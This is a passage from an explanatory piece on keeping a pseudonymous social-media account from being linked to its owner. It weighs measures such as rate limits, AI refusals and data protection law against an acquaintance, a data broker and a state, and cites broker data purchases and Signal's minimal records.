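| Rate limits | No effect | Raises costs | Little effect |
| AI refusals | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
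| Data protection law | Rarely applies | Helps if a regulator can reach the company | Separate rules, with broad exceptions |

An acquaintance has few resources but knows a lot about the person. Nora's former colleague recognises her face in any photo, however well she has cloaked it, and may identify her as Kiln Hare from one story about a kiln that exploded. The GDPR doesn't apply to what he does for purely personal purposes, though it can apply if he publishes a dossier online. Her best protection against him is to leave out stories about events that other people witnessed.

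A data broker knows nothing about Nora in particular and has no reason to spend much on her, so small obstacles can make her accounts harder to link if they affect the attributes the broker relies on. Changing her photo does little if she uses the same email address for both accounts and a shop has sold that address to the broker.

A state can use the broker's methods as well as its own legal powers. US immigration authorities have bought phone location data from brokers and paid for Clearview's face search, according to Techdirt's *clearview* coverage. Deleting data at a broker can remove that source, but a state can also order a network to reveal the email addresses, phone numbers and internet connections behind an account. Those can link Kiln Hare to Nora even if nothing in her profile or posts does.

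The most dependable protection against such an order is for the network not to have the records. When a US grand jury demanded a user's data from the messaging service Signal in 2021, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. A social network has to store posts and friendships to work, but it could delete login records sooner and ask for less information when people sign up.
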